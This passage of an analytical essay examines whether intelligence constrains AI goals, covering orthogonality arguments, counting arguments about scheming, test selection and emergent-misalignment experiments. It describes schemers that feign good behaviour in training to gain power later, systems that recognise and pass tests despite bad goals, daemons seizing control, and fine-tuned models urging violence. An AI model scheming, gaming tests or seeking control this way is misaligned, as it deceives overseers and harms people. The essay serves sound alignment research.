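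The example supports that reply, at least for ideal agents. Suppose both agents see evidence that is four times as likely in the second world as in the first. The first agent's probabilities become 1/5 and 4/5, and it now prefers b, by 2.6 to 1.6. The second agent's become 1/3 and 2/3, and it also prefers b, by 13/6 to 4/3. Their choices still match because the evidence affects both sets of probabilities in the same way. A defender can therefore treat the product of an agent's initial probabilities and its utilities as fixed while the agent learns, even if there may be no unique way to divide that product into beliefs and values.

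Taylor also thinks Yudkowsky's payment argument relies on this kind of exchange, since it replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief that aliens will pay for them. She accepts that people could plan for the payment, but points out that more intelligent people would form different beliefs about which aliens were honest and what they would count as a paperclip. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake doesn't need to judge whether aliens are honest, but it still has to decide what counts as a paperclip.

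### Logical induction

The reply about ideal agents assumes that an agent immediately sees the consequences of its beliefs. To model agents that don't, Taylor uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A growing collection of programs bets on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. Over time, the prices of provable statements approach 1 and those of refutable statements approach 0.

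Some statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Their prices can approach different values in different markets, so better reasoning doesn't bring every logical inductor to the same beliefs. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality. But reasoning can still change these prices. Suppose a market prices statement A at 0.3 and statement B at 0.9, and the prover then shows that B implies A. Since A must be at least as probable as B, at least one price has to change. One market might settle on 0.4 for both statements and another on 0.8, so the two would still disagree.

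To model values, we can add a symbol for utility, so that some statements are about how good an outcome is. The prices of those statements will also change as trading uncovers connections between them. Taylor concludes that this model doesn't divide into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed.

Whether the agent's goal has changed depends on how its axioms define utility. If they define a plan's utility as the number of paperclips it will produce, further reasoning can change the agent's estimate of that number but not its goal. Taylor's argument is more convincing if the axioms leave the utility of some outcomes open, because the agent's reasoning then helps to determine what it values. Many human values are probably incomplete in this way.

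One commenter thought strong orthogonality already allows for undecidable statements. If an undecidable statement affects which action best serves a goal, working out how to achieve the goal is harder, and a paid planner would have the same problem. This reply works for statements about the effects of actions, but not for gaps in the goal itself, which a paid planner could fill by asking the employer.

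Taylor also argues that simple designs with separate parts for beliefs and goals may fail when they have a great deal of computing power. If the part that forms beliefs searches through enough programs, it may find one that is an agent, and that agent may manipulate the system's predictions to gain control. Researchers call such a program an optimization daemon. This is a serious concern for designers, but the agent that took over would also be intelligent and have its own goal, and the argument doesn't show which goals would survive. Another commenter was confident that designers could build a defence against daemons, but didn't describe one.

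### Ontological crises

A goal usually refers to things in an agent's model of the world, or ontology, and learning can change that model. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* describes how an agent's utility function may no longer be well defined after the agent replaces its model. The agent then has to decide what its goal means in the new model before it can plan.

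De Blanc proposed translating each state in the new model into states in the old one, using probabilities where there is no exact match. The agent looks for the translation that makes the effects of its actions as similar as possible in the two models. It then gives each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into. Suppose an agent's old model contains a north room worth 1 and a south room worth 0, and its new model adds a corridor between them. If the best translation treats the corridor as each room with probability 0.5, standing in the corridor is worth 0.5.

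The agent needed a value for the corridor, but its old goal didn't include one. A different measure of similarity might produce a different value. Taylor says the translation would be straightforward if a new model agreed with the old one and only added detail, but that changes in physics haven't worked like this. Relativity, for example, does not just add detail to Newton's picture of space and time. An agent could choose the translation that distorts its old picture least, but it would still need a way to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks choosing one is more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality.

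Taylor argues against strong orthogonality on the grounds that intelligence affects an agent's ontology, the concepts it uses to describe the world, which in turn affects its goal. Taylor thinks paperclips make most sense as a goal at around human intelligence and become a less natural category for a more intelligent agent. A superintelligence that thought in terms of fundamental physics would have to maintain a translation between that physics and the concept of a paperclip.

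The weak thesis may also be false if some goals are incompatible with an accurate understanding of the world. One test case on the Arbital page is a powerful agent that wants to maximize phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that early chemists thought burning materials released. As with Armstrong's example of disproving modus ponens, an intelligent agent could keep trying only until it was certain that it couldn't succeed. This is a real exception to a thesis about agents that can effectively pursue their goals, but it depends on a false belief about chemistry, so it doesn't extend to goals about things that exist, such as paperclips.

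Defenders can also reply that revising the description of a goal need not change the goal. Someone who wants water and learns that it is H₂O still wants the same thing. A jade collector who learns that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, has a harder decision. Collecting both would keep the goal close to its original meaning, while collecting only jadeite would narrow it, and the collector's earlier desire may not determine which to do. A paperclip maximizer that learns atomic physics seems more like the person who wants water, because it can understand what its paperclips are made of and keep making them.

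If a designer included a rule for interpreting the goal in new ontologies, the rule could count as part of the goal. The agent would then be following its original goal when it applied the rule, and the extra code would be part of L(g). But it is hard to write a rule that works for concepts nobody has thought of yet. One commenter thought the weak thesis would still hold, because arbitrarily intelligent agents should be able to have any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality. That claim doesn't cover goals that begin in a less accurate ontology.

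Maintaining a translation would probably take some extra effort, which would make strong orthogonality false if "no extra difficulty" means none at all. But a highly intelligent agent already has to deal with engineers, machines and markets, so it needs everyday concepts as well as physics. Keeping one more everyday concept might take very little effort. Taylor hasn't shown that it would take enough to noticeably affect how well the agent works.

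### Symmetries noticed through reflection

People sometimes change their values when they notice that they have treated similar things differently. Taylor gives several examples, including the argument that people are too averse to risk. Suppose someone always refuses a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and winning $110, however rich they are, and an extra dollar is never worth more to them when they are richer. If they maximize expected utility, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least one-eleventh with every $210 of extra wealth. After 100 such steps, when they are $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 as much as before. Few people would endorse that on reflection, so they have a reason to reconsider refusing the bet.

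Another of Taylor's examples is personal identity. People may think that they survive only if their atoms do, then change their minds when they consider that an identical arrangement of other atoms would make no difference. She says that people who have thought more about these topics are more likely to accept such arguments, though she doesn't cite a survey. She considers these changes in values, which are hard to explain as new information about how to satisfy a fixed utility function.

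If she is right, they are evidence against the idea that an agent's values stay the same while it reflects. But noticing a conflict doesn't determine how to resolve it. The person who refuses the bet could start accepting it, accept it only when they are rich, or decide that expected utility is a bad guide to decisions about money. A paperclip maximizer might also have little to correct, because it already treats all paperclips alike.

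Taylor adds that human brains don't seem to keep values in a separate component that language and reflection leave unchanged. She acknowledges that this doesn't rule out orthogonality for superintelligences. Human reflection may therefore be better evidence about minds with vague or conflicting values than about all intelligent agents.

### Land's argument against orthogonality

Land goes further than Taylor, because he thinks changes in values have a direction. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's blog post *Against Orthogonality*, in which Land objects to the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. He claims that the instrumental goals Omohundro identified, including self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity, "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

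Land's main support for this claim is historical. He writes that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." "Hypertrophy" here is the growth of a means until it becomes an end. Curiosity, for example, may have helped our ancestors survive, but people now study distant galaxies even though this doesn't help them survive. Land thinks the process leads towards intelligence that seeks more intelligence.

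Pollack thinks the historical claim may be true, but he calls the claim that nobody could find purposes outside nature a statement of faith. He adds that if there are no such purposes, he is free to choose any goals he likes, including loving his neighbour. So someone who accepts Land's account of where values came from can still keep the values they have.

Land's history also seems to count against his conclusion. If means can become ends, evolution has produced many different ends, such as friendship, music and revenge, which people pursue even when they don't help anyone survive. Engineers can also write other ends into programs, such as winning at chess, and these did not have to begin as means to the program's survival.

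In Land's version of the story of Gandhi's pill, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Land thinks that refusing it would mean trusting something more than intelligence, which he considers self-defeating. One critic replied that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what preserving his values would involve. A paperclip maximizer that expected the pill to lead to fewer paperclips could also refuse it without contradicting itself.

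A more general problem for diagonality is that consistent agents can have many different utility functions and initial probabilities. Suppose two equally intelligent agents both want paperclips. Each can use some metal to make one paperclip here or send it beyond the furthest region they will ever observe, where it will become three paperclips if space continues and none if it doesn't. An agent that gives a probability of 0.9 to space continuing expects 2.7 paperclips from sending the metal, so it sends the metal. An agent that gives a probability of 0.2 expects only 0.6, so it makes one paperclip here. If no evidence bears on whether space continues, further learning may not bring their probabilities closer. Agents with different utility functions could choose differently even if their probabilities were the same.

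These free choices don't prove that diagonality is false. As one of Taylor's commenters pointed out, rational agents might have to satisfy further conditions beyond the known consistency conditions. But someone who claims that all goals converge needs to say what they are. Even "seek more intelligence" might not identify a single goal. Leike and Hutter showed that which agent counts as most intelligent can depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, so two agents could both seek maximum intelligence but aim for different designs.

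### How much could goals still differ?

Obliqueness allows for anything between slight changes in goals and near-convergence. Taylor roughly guesses that values are 3 degrees away from diagonal, which would make them almost entirely dependent on intelligence, but she says it is unclear what question the guess answers. One commenter suggested 60 degrees. Cooper's point about axes implies that an angle has no clear meaning when goals have no natural order.

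A count of distinct goals would be easier to interpret. Suppose 1,000 agents begin with different goals and all become much more intelligent. If they end up with 1,000 different goals, there is no convergence, though their goals may still have changed. If they all end up with the same goal, convergence is complete. If they end up with 40 goals, intelligence has had a large effect, but an agent's original goal can still greatly affect which of the 40 it ends up with.

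Wei Dai also replied to Taylor that AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems suitable goals, was as important as ever if superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and only some of those values match ours or what ours should be. Taylor disagreed because she thought people would have less influence over the outcome and that translating human values into a superintelligence's concepts would always change them. She considered it impossible to align a superintelligence with existing human values. Dai answered that her failure to find a satisfactory method of translation was very weak evidence that none exists.

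## What does an agent's intelligence tell us about its likely goals?

What we can infer about an agent's goals from its intelligence depends on how the agent came to exist. An animal that plans well almost certainly wants food, because animals that didn't seek food died out. A chess program may plan better than any animal, at least at chess, but it doesn't seek food.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* concludes that large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, have no drive to survive or dominate. Much of its case rests on how they differ from living things. Living things have to keep producing and repairing themselves or they die, and natural selection has given them drives that help. For example, an animal that spits out bitter berries avoids poison that would have killed it. Large language models produce their output for people and did not evolve by keeping themselves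 alive. Whether or not the paper's conclusion is true of every such system, a link between intelligence and self-preservation in animals is weak evidence of the same link in machines.

### The process and the reference class

One reader of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggested reframing the question about goals as how probable a set of values is, given an agent's environment and development. The phrase "a random possible mind" leaves out both, and nobody has said what process would select such a mind. Choosing a one-megabyte program at random would be a definite process, but no developer builds AI that way, and using a different programming language could give a different mix of goals.

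Even when the process is clear, the same agent belongs to several reference classes, or groups of cases we might use to estimate a probability. Suppose 700 of 1,000 AI systems have acceptable goals. A new system comes from a training method that produced 50 of the 1,000, and 20 of those 50 have acceptable goals. The company that built it has used the method only twice before, and both systems have acceptable goals. The three groups suggest probabilities of 70%, 40% and 100% that the new system's goals are acceptable. The 40% figure is a better guide than the 70% figure because it takes the training method into account, but two systems are too few to justify much confidence in the 100% figure.

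We have no record of past superintelligences, so we have to estimate their likely goals from weaker systems or from an understanding of the process that produces goals. That process may work differently once systems are much more capable.

### Equal probabilities depend on the list

Someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals might give every goal the same probability. This is the principle of indifference. Its results depend on how we list the goals, even when we have learned nothing new about the agent. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, staples or human welfare. If each has the same probability, the chance that it wants human welfare is 1/3. If we count paperclips and staples together as office supplies, the chance is 1/2. If we keep them separate but divide human welfare into health, knowledge and friendship, the list has five goals, and the chance that the agent wants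 one of those three is 3/5.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox in geometry. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle has three correct values, depending on how we choose the chord. If we choose its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle, it is 1/4.

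### From many bad goals to a probably bad goal

People who expect AI to be dangerous often argue that a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and that humans could survive alongside only a few of them. They conclude that unless training selects strongly for those few, the superintelligence will probably have a goal that humans could not survive alongside.

We can separate what the count contributes from what the process contributes. Let N be the number of goals of each kind, and s the average probability that the process selects any one goal of that kind. Then:

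P(acceptable) / P(unacceptable) = (N acceptable / N unacceptable) × (s acceptable / s unacceptable)

Suppose there are a million unacceptable goals for every acceptable one. If the process that gives an agent its goal is equally likely to select any of them, the odds are a million to one against an acceptable goal. If it is a million times more likely to select a given acceptable goal than a given unacceptable one, the odds are even. The odds therefore depend on how likely the process is to select each goal, as well as on how many goals of each kind there are. Similarly, car factories almost always produce cars, even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

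We can't get the second ratio from the independence claim. If 95% of a developer's systems have acceptable goals at every level of intelligence, learning how intelligent one of them is doesn't change the probability that its goals are acceptable, which is still 95%.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this style of argument to one used by creationists, who count the possible amino acid sequences in a protein, point out that hardly any work, and conclude that nothing could find a working one at random. But evolution keeps small changes that help and builds on them, rather than trying sequences at random.

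### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a version of the argument that takes some account of training. It concerns schemers, AI systems that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, it has to want the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, and would collect coins so that it could pursue that goal later. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers score well. The conclusion of the "strict" counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer.

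Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, because training may favour one kind of system over another. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and Bob picks a restaurant at random, the chance that he ate Chinese food is about 91%. But if he tosses a coin to choose between the two cuisines first, the chance is 50%, and if he loves Mexican food, it may be close to zero.

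Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a large imbalance. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps could then remove the imbalance, and training a large model may involve more than a million. But this helps only if the steps favour non-schemers. A schemer that gives the same answers as a non-schemer throughout training gets the same reward, so rewarding good answers won't separate them. Carlsmith hopes that the extra reasoning scheming requires will put schemers at a disadvantage.

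He is influenced by what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. It is a reason to investigate scheming, but it doesn't yield a particular probability.

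Even the hazy version assumes that scheming would be worthwhile for agents with many different goals. Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that a scheming system behaves the same way in training whether it wants paperclips or staples, so further training could turn one goal into the other without affecting its reward. A system that wants paperclips and expects this change has less reason to scheme.

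### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn general rules. They use the example of a network learning to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A network that gets all the sample problems right could answer the remaining ones in 19,999^99,999,008 different ways. Almost all of these get nearly all of the remaining problems wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would memorise the sample problems and fail on new ones, but in practice networks learn to add.

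Networks that fit the training data but fail on new examples aren't hard to find, either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to behave this way. In one case, ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Networks with nearby settings fitted the training data just as well but scored below 53%, little better than guessing. Ordinary training avoided all of these, which we could not have predicted by counting the possibilities.

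They also doubt that an AI has a goal that we can count separately from its behaviour. Imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second program picks the plan it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, they think it would choose something like having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would be exploiting a flaw in the second program rather than looking for clever ways to keep the hospital out of court, so they doubt that its goal is to avoid lawsuits. The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from one of its components, but it doesn't rule out an AI that pursues a goal consistently.

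Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody can't support such a low figure, because discrediting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. Their evidence against it comes from claims about training, which they state only briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed subtle signs that it could escape. If this tendency persists in more capable systems, it is evidence against scheming.

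### Counting networks instead of behaviours

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes replied that a proper count doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise. The parody counts possible behaviours, but training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many combinations of settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 20 on-off settings. If a simple rule fixes only 5 of them, the other 15 can take any values, so 2^15 = 32,768 combinations produce that rule. Only one combination produces a complicated rule that fixes all 20. Addition is much simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so a count of settings favours addition.

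Byrnes thinks this way of counting still leaves a problem with goals. A program must spell out "helpfulness" in its settings to have it as a goal, but any settings will give it some goal. Another participant answered that once simplicity determines which outcomes are likely, counting them matters very little. We can infer that a lottery ticket will probably lose because every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly every possible value is wrong.

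The same participant described an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes was enough to fix this, although countless strange strategies would also have fitted the new examples.

Byrnes argues that such results don't settle what a much more capable AI would do, because the game-playing AI couldn't scheme. A network that has only memorised its training problems fails on new ones, but a capable schemer would answer the new ones correctly too. This seems to me the strongest reply to the parody, but it assumes that training has already produced a system that is able and willing to scheme. Byrnes accepted that if other reasons make scheming unlikely, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom.

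In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one reader defended counting against Bertrand's paradox. The reader granted that no single way of measuring the space of goals is correct, but argued that friendly goals are rare on almost every measure that doesn't have a preference for friendliness built in. The essay's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly, because they are useful on land. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that produces friendliness as reliably.

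The count may matter little in the end, judging by numbers the reader offered only as illustrations. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at about 1 in 10^9999, rising to around 20% after training on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. The count gives developers good reason not to assume that friendly goals will appear by default, but nearly all of the final estimate comes from beliefs about training.

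### Why intelligence and goals might go together

Several features of a process could make an agent's goals predictable. Such a feature makes intelligence evidence about goals only if its effect varies with the agent's intelligence. The last column of the table gives one way each feature's effect could vary.

| Source | Does it favour benign goals? | How intelligence could become evidence |
|---|---|---|
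| Designers' choices | Yes, if the designers have good aims and succeed | The best-funded teams build the most capable systems and have different aims from other teams |
| Shared training data or ancestry | Only as far as the data or ancestors do | Systems that learn more from human text absorb more of its values along with its knowledge |
| Social abilities | Partly, towards those the agent depends on | Agents need other people's help to become highly capable |
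| Ease of building | No, it makes simple goals likely | Developers reach high capability first in systems with simple goals |
| Competition | No, it makes useful goals likely | Agents whose goals hold back their intelligence lose |

Designers' choices are the most direct route to benign goals, since few developers want an AI that harms them. Belrose expects future AI systems to be much more aligned than humans, because people will have far more control over them than over one another. But developers' good intentions make benign goals likely only if their methods work. A more intelligent system should understand its instructions better. That would help if it is already trying to follow them, but could make it harder to correct if it isn't.

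A central argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote. The paper adds that an intelligence without values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. Human values help narrow the search to what is relevant.

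This is a plausible account of why language models' goals might resemble people's. But human text contains descriptions of cruelty and greed as well as kindness, and a system can learn what people value in order to predict them without sharing those values. The frame problem also gives no reason to expect human values specifically. An agent that wants paperclips needs some way of ignoring irrelevant facts, but it could treat a fact as relevant only if it bears on making paperclips.

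Common ancestry can also correlate AI systems' goals, which changes the risk even if the average chance of a bad goal stays the same. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of having a bad goal. If their goals are independent, the chance that all ten are good is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they all inherit the same goal from one original system, that chance rises to 90%, but there is a 10% chance that all ten are bad.

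The argument from social abilities is that an agent may be unable to understand or take part in social life without coming to care about others. Railton similarly suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may go together. A reader of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gave the extreme case of an environment that consists only of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better in the long run if they cooperate. Agents in that environment might all come to value cooperation, but this would be good for humans only if AI systems needed human partners. Social ability also includes skill at lying, and loyalty to one group can make an agent more dangerous to outsiders.

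Bostrom suggested that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, are easier to build. If so, an AI's goal may be quite predictable and still terrible. Byrnes's example of a very simple goal, "blackness", leaves out everything people care about.

### Competition among agents

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition will favour agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent, understand more of the world and keep their options open. An agent that wants only paperclips has to do these things too, but it must also protect its idea of a paperclip as its understanding changes, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. The essay predicts that the winners will pursue intelligence itself, but not that they will be kind to humans.

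Even a small disadvantage can be decisive if competition continues for long enough. Suppose two groups of agents start out equal, but the group that wants paperclips grows 1% less in each generation. After 500 generations it will be about 1/150 (0.99^500) the size of the other group, but after ten it will still be about 90% as large. The argument therefore supports few conclusions about the first powerful AI systems, which may not have faced many rounds of competition.

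The same calculation explains the objection that the essay considers strongest. An agent with a narrow goal might gain control of the world early and prevent further competition. The essay replies that the agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. That gives it a reason to stay intelligent, but it could do so in order to make paperclips, just as it could seek steel for that purpose. Without rivals, it may also be able to spare the 1%.

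One critic pointed out that competition doesn't always favour intelligence. Ants are very successful, and a world in which simple programs could copy themselves using almost no resources might favour huge numbers of fast, varied and fairly stupid agents. The author answered that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This may be right about ants, but it isn't clear that it would apply to software that could mutate and spread in minutes.

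The essay also uses human history as evidence, but this evidence has the same weakness as Land's history of values. The essay's list of things people have come to care about includes monasteries, animal welfare and fictional characters, which don't show a trend in one direction.

### How testing can create a correlation

People also select AI systems, by keeping those that behave well and discarding or retraining the rest. A comment on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI develops slowly and misbehaving systems don't hide their aims, deleting them would create evolutionary pressure towards friendliness. This would work only if the systems didn't hide their aims. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues more generally that we should expect AI systems to have motives that make them behave in ways that get those motives selected. Several motives can fit this description, because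 a system that wants to be helpful and one that wants to pass its tests may behave identically during testing.

A test can make a system's intelligence evidence about its goals, even if it wasn't before. Suppose developers have 1,000 less capable systems and 1,000 more capable ones, and 600 in each group have acceptable goals. Their test passes 95% of the systems with acceptable goals in both groups. It also passes 20% of the less capable systems with unacceptable goals and 60% of the more capable ones, which are better at working out how to pass.

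| | Less capable | More capable |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with acceptable goals | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Acceptable systems that pass | 570 | 570 |
| Unacceptable systems that pass | 80 | 240 |
| Share of passing systems that are acceptable | 570/650, or 88% | 570/810, or 70% |

Among the candidates, 60% have acceptable goals, and a system's capability is no evidence of whether it is one of them. Among the systems that pass the test, 1,140 of 1,460, or 78%, have acceptable goals, and learning that one of these systems is highly capable should lower that estimate to 70%. The share with acceptable goals is still higher than it was before the test, both among the highly capable systems that pass and among the others that pass.

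The relation is reversed among the systems that fail. Of the less capable systems that fail, 30 out of 350 (about 9%) have acceptable goals, compared with 30 out of 190 (about 16%) of the more capable ones. Someone who saw only the released systems would conclude that more capable systems tend to have worse goals, but would conclude the opposite from the rejected systems alone.

A different test could also reverse the relation among the systems that pass. Suppose 20% of unacceptable systems pass at both levels of capability, but less capable systems with good goals often misunderstand the questions, so only half of them pass. Then 300 of the 380 less capable systems that pass are acceptable, or 79%, compared with 88% of the more capable ones.

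Repeating a test helps only if the repeat catches unacceptable systems that passed the first time. In the less capable group from the original example, if the two tests' results were independent, about 542 acceptable systems and 16 unacceptable ones would pass both, so 97% of those passing would be acceptable. But if the 80 unacceptable systems that passed the first test did so because they could recognise a test, all 80 might pass again. The share with acceptable goals would then be about 87%, slightly lower than after the first test, because the second test would have removed only systems with acceptable goals.

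## What have studies of people and AI systems found?

To test a claim about how intelligence and goals are related, researchers have to work out what an agent's goals are. Usually they can observe only the agent's behavior, which depends on both its goals and how well it pursues them.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how hard it is to separate the two. They describe an agent as a pair. The reward function R scores each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. All the agent's skill, errors and biases belong to the planner. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair that satisfies:

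p(R) = π

Every reward function fits some planner. Suppose a machine always makes a paperclip when it could make either a paperclip or a staple. At least three pairs explain this:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Making a paperclip is worth 1 and making a staple is worth 0 | Chooses the action with the highest reward |
| Making a paperclip is worth −1 and making a staple is worth 0 | Chooses the action with the lowest reward |
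| Every action is worth 0 | Makes paperclips whatever its reward function is |

The three pairs predict the same action in every situation, so watching the machine for longer won't help.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They prove that preferring simpler pairs doesn't solve the problem, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner turns a program for the first pair into a program for the second, and this takes very little extra code. A program for the third pair needs little more than a description of what the machine does.

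They also conjecture that a realistic account of a person would be more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to include details such as how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for wine, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate.

The same difficulty affects measuring intelligence, because the first machine in the table is as good as possible at achieving its goal and the second is as bad as possible. If we knew that an agent always acted optimally, we could discover its reward function, apart from differences of scale that don't affect its choices, by observing it in enough different environments. But we can't assume that an agent always acts optimally, because even very intelligent agents make mistakes.

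People infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what approximately rational behaviour looks like. Researchers who study goals rely on similar assumptions, which may work less well for machines than for people. This makes it harder to estimate how likely certain goals are, but it doesn't count against the possibility claim, since an agent could have a definite goal that nobody can infer.

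### Intelligence and behaviour in people

If intelligence made people care about others, we might expect very few intelligent psychopaths. Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for psychopathy, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reviews later research, which has generally found only a weak association between intelligence and scores on the standard psychopathy checklist. However, many studies used total scores, which could hide opposite associations for different parts of psychopathy.

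Two studies of offenders looked at the parts of psychopathy separately. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, only the affective facet, which covers traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, was correlated with intelligence. The correlation was weak and negative, so the more intelligent offenders tended to be slightly less callous. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* reports a positive correlation of 0.19 between callousness and scores on a reasoning test, but it was not statistically significant. With only about 60 participants, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.42. Samples of offenders may also mislead, because clever psychopaths may be less likely to get caught.

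A weak correlation allows many exceptions. Suppose intelligence and callousness both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of −0.2. About 34% of people at the 98th percentile of intelligence would still be more callous than average. So even if clever people tend to be kinder, it doesn't follow that every agent above some human level of intelligence must be kind.

The evidence on helping and cooperation supports a link more strongly. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* summarises several studies, including one in which people with better verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave more, even after the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education, health and personality. It also cites a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemma games at several colleges, in which students cooperated about 5 to 8%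 more for each additional 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test.

This second result compares colleges, not individuals, and the colleges may have differed in other ways. Cooperation in a repeated game is also poor evidence of caring about the other player. For example, in a game where both players get 3 points for each round of mutual cooperation, a player who cheats a cooperative partner might get 5 points in the first round but 1 in each later round, because the partner stops cooperating. Over ten rounds, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points and one who always cheats gets 14. If nobody knows which round will be the last, a completely selfish player who understands the game has good reason to cooperate. Intelligence could therefore increase cooperation without changing anyone's final goals.

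All these studies are about humans, who share most of their evolutionary history and grow up depending on other people. They support at most an evidential claim about agents produced by human evolution and upbringing. They also cover a narrow range of intelligence compared with the range in this debate. If cooperation were 40% at colleges with the lowest possible SAT average and rose by 5 percentage points for every 100 points, it would reach 100% at the top of the scale, which is 1,200 points higher. The trend would have to stop there, and the data can't show how an agent far more intelligent than any student would behave.

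### Retraining an AI without making it much less capable

Researchers can train copies of one AI model on different data and see whether the copies behave differently while remaining about equally capable. Jan Betley and colleagues did an experiment of this kind with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples) using 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humans. Matched control models did not behave this way. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

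In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked the models 44 questions that might reveal malicious intentions. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When someone needed money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o with no safety training.

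Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. The incorrect answers in the first experiment came from a model told to be wrong, so copying them might have transferred much of that model's disposition. A score carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the original model already represents it internally.

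The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, when each answered 168 questions from other fields eight times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the original result in GPT-4o, but found a consistent effect from insecure code in only two of twelve open-source models. Both were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

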